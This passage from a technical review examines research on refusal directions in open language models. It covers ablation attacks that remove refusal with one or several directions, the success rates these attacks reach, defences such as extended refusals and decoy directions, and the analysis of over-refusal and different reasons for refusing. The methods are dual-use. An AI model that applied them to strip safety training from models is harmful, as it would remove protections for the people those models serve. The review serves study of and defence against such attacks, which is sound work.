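The difference is very large and appears in all three models. Ablation also did more damage to the models with extended refusals. In the smaller Qwen model, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 26.7 to 49.5, and in Llama 2 the share of coherent responses fell from 100% to 89%. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become more entangled with other abilities.

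They say the training spreads the safety signal over several dimensions, and they cite as evidence that ablation shrinks the distance between harmful and benign averages less in their models. But distance doesn't predict refusal here. After ablation, the original Llama 2 has a distance of 83 and refuses 21% of the questions, while the version with extended refusals has a distance of 61 and refuses 93%.

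The training may also change when refusal is determined. If a response opens with "I'm sorry", refusal must be determined by the end of the prompt, where researchers estimate the direction, but if the model first writes a neutral overview, this can happen a paragraph later. The refusal could then still depend on one direction that barely shows in the activations used for the estimate. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, similarly describe the method as spreading refusal over token positions. Estimating a direction at the point where the explicit refusal begins could test this explanation.

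The experiment also lacks a control group trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from extra safety training. There appears to be no later test of extended refusals against other attacks. Brugere and colleagues discuss the method but leave it out of their comparison of seven defences.

Still, how a developer trains refusal clearly affects how well removing one direction works, as Labunets's experiments on a much smaller model had suggested. Asking how many dimensions refusal has in language models generally is therefore a little misleading, because the number can differ between two copies of the same model after different safety training.

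### A poor estimate, a wrong offset or a strict judge

Refusal could still lie along a single direction if the surviving refusals reflect poor measurement, most plausibly a bad estimate of that direction. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), ablation lowered the refusal score of an undefended Llama 3 8B only from 10.0 to 5.7, whereas Arditi and colleagues had nearly eliminated refusal phrases in the same model. The scales differ, but the contrast suggests that Truong's estimate missed much of the direction.

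Developers can cause this error on purpose. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) edits a few neurons so that harmful prompts produce a large signal orthogonal to the refusal direction. This decoy dominates the difference in means, so ablation removes the decoy and leaves refusal intact. In Llama 3 8B, the edit lowered the attack success rate from 85% to 1.8%. Re-estimating the direction after each ablation raised the rate back to as much as 65%. The attack then had to remove more directions to suppress refusal, although the original refusal mechanism was still in place.

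Abu Shairah and colleagues re-estimated the direction after training, so they did not ablate an outdated one. But all their candidates were differences in means, and a gradient search like that of Wollschläger and colleagues might find a direction that works better. *INSEP* has the same gap. It trains a model to keep refusing while its harmful and benign activations overlap along the difference in means, but Brugere and colleagues state that they did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. Directions can also move during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) notes that an attempt to re-estimate one throughout fine-tuning gave very unstable results.

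A wrong offset explains less of what remains after ablation. Brugere and colleagues compared plain ablation with an affine edit, which includes an offset, on Qwen2.5 7B, using a harm score from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.80 after ablation and 0.58 after the affine edit, so the offset weakened the intervention. With the ART defence, the scores were 0.16 and 0.37, so a better reference point may well have exposed refusals that were less robust than they looked. With the LAT defence, the affine edit was again much weaker, scoring 0.11 against 0.61 for ablation. Abu Shairah and colleagues used only plain ablation, so the effect of an offset on extended refusals is unknown.

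The choice of judge matters more for extended refusals than for short ones. Abu Shairah and colleagues asked a language model whether each response was safe and counted every safe response as a refusal, so an ablated model that wrote only the neutral overview would count as refusing. Llama Guard 3 gave similar rates, between 89% and 95%, but it also classifies safety, not refusal. Incoherent text is a less likely explanation for these high rates, because Llama Guard 3 labelled nearly all the collapsed Gemma text in Dang and Ngo's sample as harmful.

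A low harm score from a judge can mean that a model refuses harmful requests, refuses nearly everything, or no longer answers properly. When Brugere and colleagues tested Truong's defence on Gemma 2 2B, the average harm score was only 0.007, but just 17% of the model's answers addressed the question. With the LAT defence, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.003 for harm but refused 86% of benign prompts.

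## Sets of directions and larger models, 2025 to 2026

If ablating one direction leaves part of refusal in place, a natural next step is to ablate several together. The cone search can find them, but it runs the whole model forwards and backwards at every step, which is slow for reasoning models (those that write long chains of thought before they answer). Researchers have also derived sets of directions from recorded activations by averaging within topics, fitting a map of points to harmful prompts, and examining how a fitted classifier changes across activation space.

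### Averages within topics

Winninger (2025), in *Research note*, reasoned that if a large model represents different kinds of harmful content differently, each topic should have its own refusal direction. To test this, Winninger took 1,271 harmful prompts from public collections and paired each with a harmless counterpart written by a language model, such as a question about making a website instead of a bomb. Winninger then grouped the harmful prompts by topic and computed a difference in means for each group.

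With one topic, the method gives the ordinary difference in means. With several topics, the ordinary difference in means is the average of the topic directions, weighted by the number of prompts in each topic. The method therefore yields more than one direction whenever the topic directions differ.

The topic directions had cosine similarities of around 0.3 with one another. Some of the differences between them may reflect different ways of refusing. But a direction computed from one topic can also pick up features of that topic, and an average over a small group of prompts is noisy. When Winninger ablated one, two and then three topic directions in Qwen 3 8B, the responses moved steadily from refusal towards detailed answers. At that stage, Winninger had not checked how the model performed on harmless tasks.

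Winninger also argues for several dimensions by comparing the difference in means with the direction of a trained probe. In Llama 3.2 1B, their cosine was as low as 0.39, whereas Winninger would expect 1 if refusal were one-dimensional. This expectation seems too strict, because a probe's direction also depends on how activations vary around their averages. It can therefore diverge from the difference in means even if the two groups differ along just one direction.

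### Self-organising maps

In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, Piras, Mura and colleagues kept a single average for harmless prompts but replaced the harmful average with several points. They used a self-organising map, a grid of points called neurons that spread out over a set of data. At each step, the method picks the activation x of a random harmful prompt, finds the nearest neuron, and moves it and its neighbours on the grid towards x:

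w ← w + αθ(x − w)

Here w is a neuron's position and α is the step size. The factor θ is 1 for the nearest neuron and smaller for neurons farther from it on the grid. After many steps, each neuron sits in a region where harmful prompts are common. Subtracting the harmless average from each neuron's position gives a set of candidate directions.

A map with one neuron reproduces the difference in means. For example, say the neuron starts at 0, the activations are 2, 4 and 9, and the step size α is 1, then 1/2, then 1/3. The neuron moves to 2, then 3, then 5, the average of the three activations. Piras and colleagues prove that a single neuron also comes arbitrarily close to the average with a fixed step size, if the step is small enough.

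The map groups prompts by their activations instead of their topics, and the two groupings can differ a lot. When the team sorted prompts by their dataset's four broad harm categories, the groups overlapped heavily in activation space. Their silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.168, compared with 0.408 for a map with four neurons. The map has an advantage because the method fits it to those same activations. The team compared only the groupings, so the scores don't show which directions would remove more refusal.

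### Results on eight models

The full map gave 16 candidate directions. For each set size from two to seven, Piras and colleagues searched for the combination whose ablation produced the most harmful answers on a validation set, according to the HarmBench classifier. They then tested the chosen sets on 159 other HarmBench requests. The baselines were the difference-in-means direction and a single direction optimised by the method of Wollschläger and colleagues. The last model in the table, Mistral 7B RR, has a defence that disrupts its activations when it starts to produce harmful content.

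| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | Optimised direction | Two map directions | Best set of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 15% | 32% | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen 7B | 43% | 81% | 83% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 46% | 75% | 46% | 75% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13% | 88% | 89% | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18% | 78% | 76% | 89% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 39% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
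| Mistral 7B RR | 0% | 5% | 1% | 16% | 26% |

The best set of directions scored higher than both single directions in every model, and its gain over the difference in means ranged from 6 points in Qwen2.5 3B to 73 in Llama 3 8B. The set also scored higher than two jailbreak methods that optimise the wording of each prompt, except on Llama 3 8B, where one of them did slightly better.

Some of the gain from using sets may, however, come from better selection. The team tried up to 512 combinations for each set size and chose among them by the judge's verdict on full answers. They chose the difference in means by how much ablating it lowered the probability of typical refusal words, and they did not run the larger search over single directions. The weak baseline on Llama 3 8B also suggests that selection mattered, because ablating one direction had worked much better on that model in 2024, although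 with different prompts and a different judge.

The system prompt is another likely explanation for the Llama 2 result. Piras and colleagues tested every model with its default system prompt, which had already made ablation less effective on Llama 2 in 2024 tests. In those tests, removing one direction without the prompt gave a higher success rate than Piras and colleagues' best set of directions achieved with it. The additional directions may thus have worked partly by weakening the model's response to the system prompt.

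### Seven directions are not seven dimensions

The map directions overlap with one another and with the difference in means. Most of their cosines are close to 1 in Qwen2.5 3B, but a few pairs in Llama 3 8B have cosines as low as 0.17. Piras and colleagues conclude that refusal is a continuous surface described by many related directions.

This overlap affects the result because the team ablated the directions one after another, which removes the whole subspace when the directions are orthogonal but not when they overlap. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the directions are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.8, ablating the first direction gives (0, 4), and then ablating the second gives (−1.92, 2.56). Removing the plane they span would give (0, 0).

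Ablating the second direction leaves much of the activation in place and pushes its component along the first direction below zero. If that component drives refusal, the second ablation acts partly like subtracting the first direction. Ablating seven overlapping directions could therefore suppress refusal better than ablating one, even if refusal depends on only one dimension.

Piras and colleagues also measured the activations after ablation. In Llama 2, ablating seven directions reduced the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations from 8.82 to 2.18, and the spread of the harmful activations from 5.85 to 1.25. In every model, attacks succeeded more often when the spread was smaller. But removing directions that distinguish harmful prompts from one another will reduce their spread whether or not those directions control refusal. The team did not measure how the ablations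 affected the models' general abilities.

### Recursive feature machines

Winninger's method, presented in July 2026, starts by training a classifier with the recursive feature machine, an algorithm that Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). The algorithm uses kernel regression to fit a function f that predicts 1 for activations from harmful prompts and 0 for those from harmless ones. The prediction for a new activation is a weighted sum over the training prompts, and prompts with similar activations have more influence.

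The algorithm then looks at the gradient of f at each training prompt. The gradient g is a vector that points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The average gradient outer product is the matrix

M = average of g gᵀ over all training prompts

where g gᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of g. For any direction v of length 1,

vᵀMv = average of (g · v)²

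so M gives the average squared rate at which the prediction changes along v. The leading eigenvector of M is the direction in which this rate is highest, the next is the highest among directions orthogonal to the first, and so on. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes these eigenvectors as the directions in the input that most influence a predictor's output.

Suppose the gradient is (2, 0) at half the prompts and (0, 1) at the other half. Then M has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their eigenvalues, 2 and 0.5, are the average squared rates of change along them.

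The algorithm then uses M to redefine similarity, giving more weight to differences along the leading directions, and fits f again. The method is called recursive because it repeats these steps several times.

If f were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and M would contain only the direction that a linear probe finds. That direction equals the difference in means if activations vary equally and without correlation in all directions around their averages. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which applied the algorithm to language models, recommends it when the answer depends on more than one dimension or is a nonlinear function of a few. Winninger adds that earlier work on refusal used only the leading eigenvector.

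The number of eigenvectors isn't a reliable count of refusal mechanisms, for two reasons. The labels mark harm, not refusal, so f may use signals that the model doesn't use to refuse. The matrix M also squares the gradient, which discards its sign. In the earlier example, a model refuses when the single quantity a + b² is high. At the points (1, 2) and (1, −2), the gradients are (1, 4) and (1, −4), and M has 1 and 16 on its diagonal. The leading direction is therefore (0, 1), even though adding it makes refusal more likely at the first point and less likely at the second.

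To suppress refusal, Winninger removes the first eigenvector's component completely and the others in proportion to their eigenvalues:

x′ = x − Σ (μᵢ / μ₁)(x · vᵢ)vᵢ

where μᵢ is the eigenvalue of vᵢ. With eigenvalues of 2 and 0.5, this removes all of the first component and a quarter of the second. The aim is to limit damage to other abilities.

### The Qwen results by number of directions

Winninger tested four Qwen 3 reasoning models and Qwen2.5 7B, which doesn't reason before answering. The directions came from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic, in English, French, Chinese and Japanese. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench. The kernel columns refer to the recursive feature machine, and the last two columns show the topic averages and the cone search, each with five directions.

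| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | Kernel, 1 | Kernel, 3 | Kernel, 5 | Topics, 5 | Cone, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% | 74% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% | 91% | 56% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% | 12% | not tested |

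In Qwen 3 8B, the difference-in-means direction barely affects refusal, while five kernel directions raise attack success to 73%. In Qwen 3 14B, five directions reach only 19%. Winninger concludes that a single direction is not enough in larger models and suggests that these models represent complex behaviours in subspaces with more dimensions.

One direction works much better on Qwen2.5 7B than on Qwen 3 8B, though the two models are almost the same size. The decline may therefore also come from differences in their training or in whether they reason before answering. Results improve unevenly as directions are added. In Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen 3 1.7B, three kernel directions do no better than one, but going from three to five adds more than 20 points.

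The comparison with the cone search is slightly uneven. Winninger trained the cones on a different set of prompts, mostly in English, with the models' reasoning switched off. Some of the prompts for the other methods came from HarmBench, so some of the test requests may also have been used to find those methods' directions.

### Controls and side effects

Ablation might weaken refusal simply by disturbing the model. To test this, Winninger ablated one, three and five random directions. Attack success rose from 22% to 45% in Qwen 3 1.7B, but refusal did not fall in the other models. In the 8B and 14B models, ablating ten random directions also had no effect.

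This control is useful but easy to pass. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, five random directions together account for about 0.1% of an activation's squared length on average, so ablating them hardly changes the activation. A harder control would ablate directions that are unrelated to harm but along which activations vary a lot.

MMLU scores were mostly stable in the larger models. Qwen 3 8B's score held after several ablations, so general damage probably doesn't explain its 73%. Qwen 3 14B's score fell, and Winninger could not explain why. The edit did some general damage to that model but left most refusals in place.

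### Later directions barely induce refusal

If a kernel direction controls refusal, adding it to activations on harmless prompts should make the model refuse. In Qwen 3 8B, the first direction does this. The second causes some refusals but soon turns the output into nonsense, the third and fourth have almost no effect, and the fifth never causes a refusal. Removing the later directions while leaving the first in place also reduces refusal only a little.

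Winninger suggests that this could come from an implementation error or a misunderstanding of how the subspace is arranged. Another possible explanation is that the average gradient outer product discards the sign of the gradients, so adding a direction may push different prompts opposite ways. The later directions may instead mainly correct the first one. In any of these cases, the five-dimensional subspace is not a refusal cone as Wollschläger and colleagues define it, because every direction in such a cone must be able to induce refusal.

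### The 14B result

There is strong evidence that the low scores on Qwen 3 14B come from the method. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) ablated a single difference-in-means direction in the same model and raised attack success on JailbreakBench from 11% to 91%. Adding that direction reduced the model's compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%. The two studies used different test prompts and judges, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 91% and 6%.

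How each team chose where to intervene may matter more. Zhao, Fu and colleagues picked the place where ablation reduced refusal most. Winninger picked layers by how accurately the classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts, but a layer can be good for detecting harm without being good for controlling refusal. Labunets similarly warns that stable rank can be high in a layer whose refusal direction has little effect on behaviour.

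The choice of harmless prompts may also have contributed to the 14B result. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that in Qwen 3.5 2B, directions from harmful and harmless prompts on the same topics did not reduce refusal at any layer tested, while directions from unmatched harmless prompts could eliminate it. The paper attributes the failure to the matched directions being too short. This explanation is doubtful for standard ablation, which rescales each direction to length 1, although a small difference between averages is harder to estimate accurately. Matching can't fully explain the 14B result, because Winninger used matched pairs in every model and they worked well in the smaller ones.

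### Judges and model families

Winninger calls the measurement of refusal the main problem with the study. Two language models, one stricter than the other, judged the answers and agreed on 84% of them. Differences of a few points, such as 72% for the cone and 74% for the topic averages in Qwen2.5 7B, therefore mean little. The rise from 7% to 73% in Qwen 3 8B is too large to dismiss for that reason, although another judge could easily give different exact values.

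All five models come from one developer, and results from Qwen models do not always hold for other models. Joad and colleagues took one direction from each of 11 sets of refusals and tested how ablating it affected refusals from all the sets. In Qwen 7B, ablating one of these directions removed most refusals across the sets. In Gemma 2 9B, each of the 11 directions removed less than 15% of refusals on average, and most removed almost none.

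A larger survey also gives little support for a simple link with model size. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) measured how far a direction-based edit could reduce refusal of cybersecurity requests in 24 open models. The reduction was largest in Kimi K2 (one trillion parameters), at 22.8 points, and was zero in Mistral Large (123 billion). Safety-training method predicted the reduction better than size did. The survey did not count directions, but its results suggest that a trend across four sizes of Qwen 3 is weak evidence for a general law.

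### More mechanisms or a better estimate of one

If removing more directions reduces refusal further, the model may have several refusal mechanisms, or one estimated direction may have been slightly wrong and the others made up for the error. Suppose a model refuses when the first number of its activation is above 1. Harmless prompts average (0, 0), and two harmful prompts give (4, 0) and (4, 6). The difference in means is (4, 3), while a map with two neurons would ideally give the directions (4, 0) and (4, 6).

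| What is removed | Result for (4, 0) | Result for (4, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (4, 3) | (1.44, −1.92), refuses | (−1.44, 1.92), answers |
| The plane of both map directions | (0, 0), answers | (0, 0), answers |
| First map direction only, (4, 0) | (0, 0), answers | (0, 6), answers |

Removing two dimensions can work better than removing the difference in means even when refusal depends on one number and removing the right single direction would work just as well. To tell whether this is happening in a real model, researchers would need to search the subspace they removed for its best single direction, using the same judge, and compare removing that direction with removing the whole subspace. Neither Piras and colleagues nor Winninger did this. Counting directions until the gains level off, as Wang and colleagues later did, doesn't settle the question either, because the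 count depends on how good the first direction is.

Most of the available comparisons favour improving the estimate of one direction over adding more directions. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing the difference in means with one optimised direction raised attack success from 39% to 92%, and the best set of map directions added only 4 points. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared several edits on eight models from four families, with 22 to 32 billion parameters. Removing map directions reduced refusal more than removing the difference in means in all eight models, but a refined edit along a single direction reduced it even more in six. The edits differed in more than their number of directions, and Young cautions against treating the comparison as a test of geometry.

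*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) removed the part of various steering vectors that overlapped with refusal, so that steering for another trait would not weaken the model's safety. Removing one refusal direction was usually enough, and removing more mainly weakened the steering's intended effect.

Qwen 3 8B is the hardest case to explain by a poor choice of single direction. One optimised direction reached only 23% on it, while three kernel directions reached 62%, and no better single direction is known to close the gap. But the optimised direction was found with reasoning switched off, and the 14B model seemed even more resistant until another team chose its direction differently.

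## Different reasons for refusing, different directions, 2026

Most of the directions described so far come from refusals of harmful requests. The same direction might also control refusals for other reasons, such as the model lacking an ability, or each reason might have its own direction. Joad and colleagues compared several kinds of refusal in a paper released in February 2026 and since revised.

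### Eleven sets of refusals

The team drew 11 sets of prompts from four public collections.

| Reason for declining | Prompt sets |
|---|---|
| Safety or policy | General safety (two sets), hate speech, crimes and torts, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice |
| Missing ability | Tasks the model cannot perform, questions that treat it as human |
| Missing information | Incomplete requests, requests with no determinable answer |
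| Over-refusal | Prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe |

They computed a difference in means for each set, using 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. They did this in Qwen 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and published the cosines for Gemma.

Joad and colleagues describe typical cosines as 0.4 to 0.6. The average over all 55 pairs is 0.55, but the spread is wide. The cosine is −0.06 for incomplete requests and over-refusal and 0.92 for hate speech and crimes, and nearly half of the pairs are above 0.6.

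The directions fall into two clusters, one for safety and policy and one for missing ability and missing information. The average cosine is 0.71 within the safety cluster, 0.64 within the second, and 0.42 between them. The CoCoNot collection supplied all four prompt sets in the second cluster, but also one of the safety sets in the first, so the clusters don't simply reflect where the prompts came from.

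The over-refusal direction is probably mislabelled. According to the paper's appendix, it contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with its benign ones. That makes it another safety direction, which would explain why it fell in the safety cluster.

In a separate check, the team isolated real over-refusals by contrasting refused benign prompts with answered ones. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction from refused harmful prompts. If the usual direction tracked only refusal, refused benign prompts should lie far along it. The low cosine suggests that the usual direction also carries a good deal of information about harm, although the over-refusal estimates were noisier.

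### Different directions, similar steering

The team compared the directions' effects on 200 test prompts, 100 harmful and 100 benign. Without steering, the model refused 50% of each group. A classifier called WildGuard identified the refusals.

With strong steering, every direction raised both rates above 90% in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, every direction except the one from incomplete requests raised both to at least 85%. The incomplete-request direction raised them to only 65% and 70% in Llama and had no real effect in Qwen.

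Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control knob, which makes the model refuse harmful and benign requests alike. What mainly differs is the wording. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along different directions gave replies such as these:

- **Treating the model as human:** it is an AI and isn't capable of stealing.
- **Incomplete requests:** "I can't understand what you're saying".
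- **Crimes and torts:** stealing is wrong, and anyone with such thoughts should get help.
- **Unqualified advice:** stealing is a serious crime, and the model is not a lawyer.

The team also had a language model classify the reasons given in 25 steered responses per direction. In Gemma, every refusal from the two missing-ability directions cited the model's limitations, and 76% of the refusals from the incomplete-request direction called the request unclear. The other models were less consistent. In Llama, the direction from questions that treat the model as human most often produced safety refusals (48%), and the direction from tasks the model cannot perform most often produced refusals that called the request unclear (40%).

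*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also finds that dissimilar directions can have similar effects, in this case on factual questions. Three directions in Qwen3 1.7B were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but pushing along any of them made most wrong answers begin like a refusal. Only about a third of those responses ended as refusals, about the same share as forcing the opening word produced. So directions at large angles to each other can have the same effect because they all change the first word.

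### What strong steering hides

When all the directions make a model refuse nearly everything, their effects will look alike. Comparing them at full strength can show that they all induce refusal, but not that they have the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones.

The appendix also reports results for weaker steering. At 30% of full strength in Gemma, all the directions produced refusal rates of 91% to 99% on harmful prompts. On benign prompts, the four missing-ability and missing-information directions produced rates of 38% to 40%, while the seven in the safety cluster produced rates of 56% to 82%.

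This could mean that the second cluster's directions are more selective, or that they need stronger steering to have the same effect. Comparing over-refusal at equal rates of refusing harmful prompts would help tell which. The Gemma results don't allow this comparison, because the model already refused between 89% and 97% of harmful prompts at the weakest setting. With the XSTest direction, for instance, it refused 96% of harmful prompts at that setting and 95% at the next, while over-refusal rose from 24% to 65%.

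A sweep of Llama at low strengths, well below saturation, is more informative. Without steering, the model refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of benign ones. At the highest strength tested, the 11 directions raised refusal to 46–60% of harmful prompts and 30–34% of benign ones. The directions still behave similarly in this range, but most raised refusal of harmful prompts more than refusal of benign ones, so weak steering is somewhat selective. The safety cluster did slightly better than the other cluster, but with 100 harmful prompts the difference could be due to chance.

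The starting rates of 44% and 26% also don't match the 50% that the balanced test set should give, so this sweep may have used different prompts or scoring. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves differ at moderate strength and converge to near-identical behaviour at full strength. The shared knob seems real, but "nearly identical" is a good description only of strong steering.

### Shared and specialised latents

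The team examined sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma and Llama to explain why different directions have similar effects. For each prompt set, they ranked latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Steering with the average direction of the top ten latents again raised refusal and over-refusal, while random latents had much weaker effects.

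On their account, the sets share a core of refusal latents, and each set also has specialised latents that affect the style. Two directions can then contain the same latents in different proportions. For example, if two latents point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), their mixtures (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

The evidence for the core is the overlap between lists of the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 latents, one list for each of 11 sets. At a middle layer, about 893 latents were reportedly on all 11 lists. This can't be right as stated, because two of the lists had only 767 latents in common, and any latent on all 11 would be on both.

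Even an overlap of 767 is far more than the 61 expected from two random lists, but tied scores could inflate it. Few latents are active at a time, so fewer than 1,000 may distinguish the prompts. If the ranking filled the remaining places with zero-scoring latents, always in the same order, the lists would share latents for reasons unrelated to refusal.

The team also rebuilt each set's direction from that set's own latents, and the rebuilt directions had cosines of roughly 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. These high cosines show that the reconstruction is accurate, not that the sets share latents.

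GPT-4 labelled each latent based on the prompts that activated it most. Several specialised latents responded to particular tasks, such as drawing portraits or transcribing audio, so they may detect the request rather than the style of refusal. The labels of shared latents depended on which prompts GPT-4 was given. It labelled one latent as public-harm communications when given the combined data, but as unsupported formats when given only CoCoNot prompts. The latent may have several meanings, or the label may mostly describe the available examples.

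The shared latents, like the dormant features found in 2025, need a separate test of whether they cause refusal in each category. The ten-latent steering is evidence that small groups of latents help cause refusal, but it used a different group for each prompt set.

### Which direction did the ablation remove?

Ablation gave more varied results than steering. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts, pooled from all 11 sets, that each model stopped refusing.

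| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 single-set directions | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| General safety, from WildGuardMix | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crimes and torts | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| "Mixed-source", as the main text reports it | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The main text concludes that a direction built from one set of prompts transfers poorly to other sets, but that a direction built from equal numbers of prompts from every set works broadly because the sets share a common core.

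The appendix describes the last row differently. The 87.1% for Qwen comes from a curated selection of prompts from WildGuardMix alone, rather than a mixture of the sets. The figures for Llama and Gemma come from mixtures that the team had filtered further, and are the best of five samples. The equal mixtures did much worse, averaging 35.0% in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma over five samples.

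Directions made from a mix of prompt sets work better than most single-set directions, but the high figures depend on which prompts the team selected. In Gemma, the curated WildGuardMix direction ended 75.8% of refusals, while the general-safety direction, from the same collection, ended 1.8%. Both directions came from safety prompts, so the reason for refusing can't explain the difference.

Gemma's figures are also too low to show that each category has its own mechanism. If each direction ended all the refusals in its own set and no others, it would end about 9% of the total, assuming sets of equal size. Most ended less than 2%, so they must have largely failed on their own sets too. These directions may have been poor choices for ablation in Gemma.

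The main text also says that ablating "the safety direction" makes safety refusals collapse, which seems to contradict the 1.8%. The supporting table, from a separate test, gives these refusal rates after ablation.

| Prompt set | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes and torts | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| General safety, from WildGuardMix | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Treating the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
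| Incomplete requests | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No determinable answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Tasks the model cannot perform | 45% | 38% | 28% |

The table's caption describes the direction only as "safety-derived". The general-safety direction in the earlier table is very unlikely to have produced these results, but the curated one could have. In Gemma, the curated direction ended 95.7% of refusals in the safety cluster and 25.0% in the other cluster. The two statements are therefore compatible if they refer to different directions, but this is an inference.

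Some refusals of prompts outside the safety cluster survive ablation, and Joad and colleagues take this as a sign of additional components. That is possible, but ablation ended more than half of the refusals even in Gemma, which originally refused all of these prompts. Some of the remaining refusals may not depend on a refusal mechanism. A model without audio output still can't sing after ablation, and it may have to ask what an incomplete question means. WildGuard labelled some requests for clarification as refusals, including a reply that asked what kind of food a friend likes before recommending a restaurant.

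### How one core could produce these results

One dimension can control refusal even when the directions for different kinds of refusal differ, have similar steering effects and transfer poorly. Suppose, for example, that a model's activations have three numbers and it refuses whenever the first is above 1. The activations average (0, 0, 0) for harmless prompts, (4, 4, 0) for safety refusals and (4, 0, 4) for missing-ability refusals, so the second and third numbers reflect the reason for refusing or the topic.

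The cosine similarity between the two refusal directions is 0.5. Adding either one to a harmless prompt raises the first number to 4, so the model refuses, perhaps in different words for each direction.

| Direction ablated | Safety prompt | Missing-ability prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, (4, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0), answers | (2, −2, 4), refuses |
| Missing ability, (4, 0, 4) | (2, 4, −2), refuses | (0, 0, 0), answers |
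| Mixture, (4, 2, 2) | (0, 2, −2), answers | (0, −2, 2), answers |

Each single-category direction fails on the other category because only part of it lies along the axis of the first number, the one refusal depends on. Averaging the categories keeps this shared part and weakens the parts that differ. A mixture can therefore work well even though refusal depends on one number, and poor transfer between categories can occur without separate refusal mechanisms.

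The example can't explain directions that fail on their own category, as most seem to in Gemma. We also can't tell from it whether the second and third numbers represent reasons for refusing or just what the prompts are about.

### Noise and a shared set of harmless prompts

An average over 32 prompts contains some noise, which lowers the measured cosine between two directions. If independent estimates of the same direction typically have a cosine of s, the measured cosine between two different directions will be about s times their true cosine.

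Joad and colleagues report values of s between 0.96 and 0.99 for the prompt sets. These are probably a little high, because some sets had fewer than 50 prompts, so repeated samples of 32 must overlap a lot. With non-overlapping samples from a much larger pool, they found a value of 0.92. At s = 0.92, an observed cosine of 0.50 would correspond to a true value of about 0.54, so noise has only a small effect on the cosines. Using up to 128 prompts per set changed Gemma's steering results by at most 4 percentage points.

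The choice of harmless prompts has the opposite effect. Ten of the 11 directions use harmless prompts from the same WildGuardMix pool, so anything unusual about that pool affects all ten. Suppose two sets of refused prompts average (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the harmless pool averages (−3, −3). Subtracting the harmless average gives directions of (6, 3) and (3, 6), which have a cosine of 0.8. If the harmless pool averaged (0, 0), the directions would be orthogonal. Some of the apparent common core may therefore come from the shared harmless pool. The XSTest direction, which has its own harmless prompts, has cosines of only −0.06 to 0.24 with the missing-ability and missing-information directions.

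### Topic in the averages

Differences in subject between the sets of prompts also affect the means. To check for them, Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every prompt that should be refused, then grouped the labels into 18 domains. Each of the 11 sets covered many domains, and politics and law appeared in all of them.

This rules out the simplest version of the topic objection, in which each set covers a different subject. But sets can cover the same domains in different proportions, and they may also differ in length or format. For example, an incomplete question is likely to be short on any topic.

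The team then rewrote prompts to change the reason for refusing while keeping the subject the same. They steered Gemma with directions from the rewritten prompts and counted how many of 50 refusals gave the intended reason.

| Rewriting | Unsteered model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety to missing ability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety to missing information | 14 | 11 |
| Safety to unsupported format | 6 | 5 |
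| Missing information to safety | 26 | 33 |
| Missing ability to safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported format to safety | 26 | 30 |

Only the first change is large. The experiment also uses an unsteered model as its baseline. A comparison with steering along the original direction would show the effect of rewriting more clearly. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions primarily track the reason for refusing. The experiment shows that the reason can matter when the subject stays the same, but it seems too weak to support "primarily".

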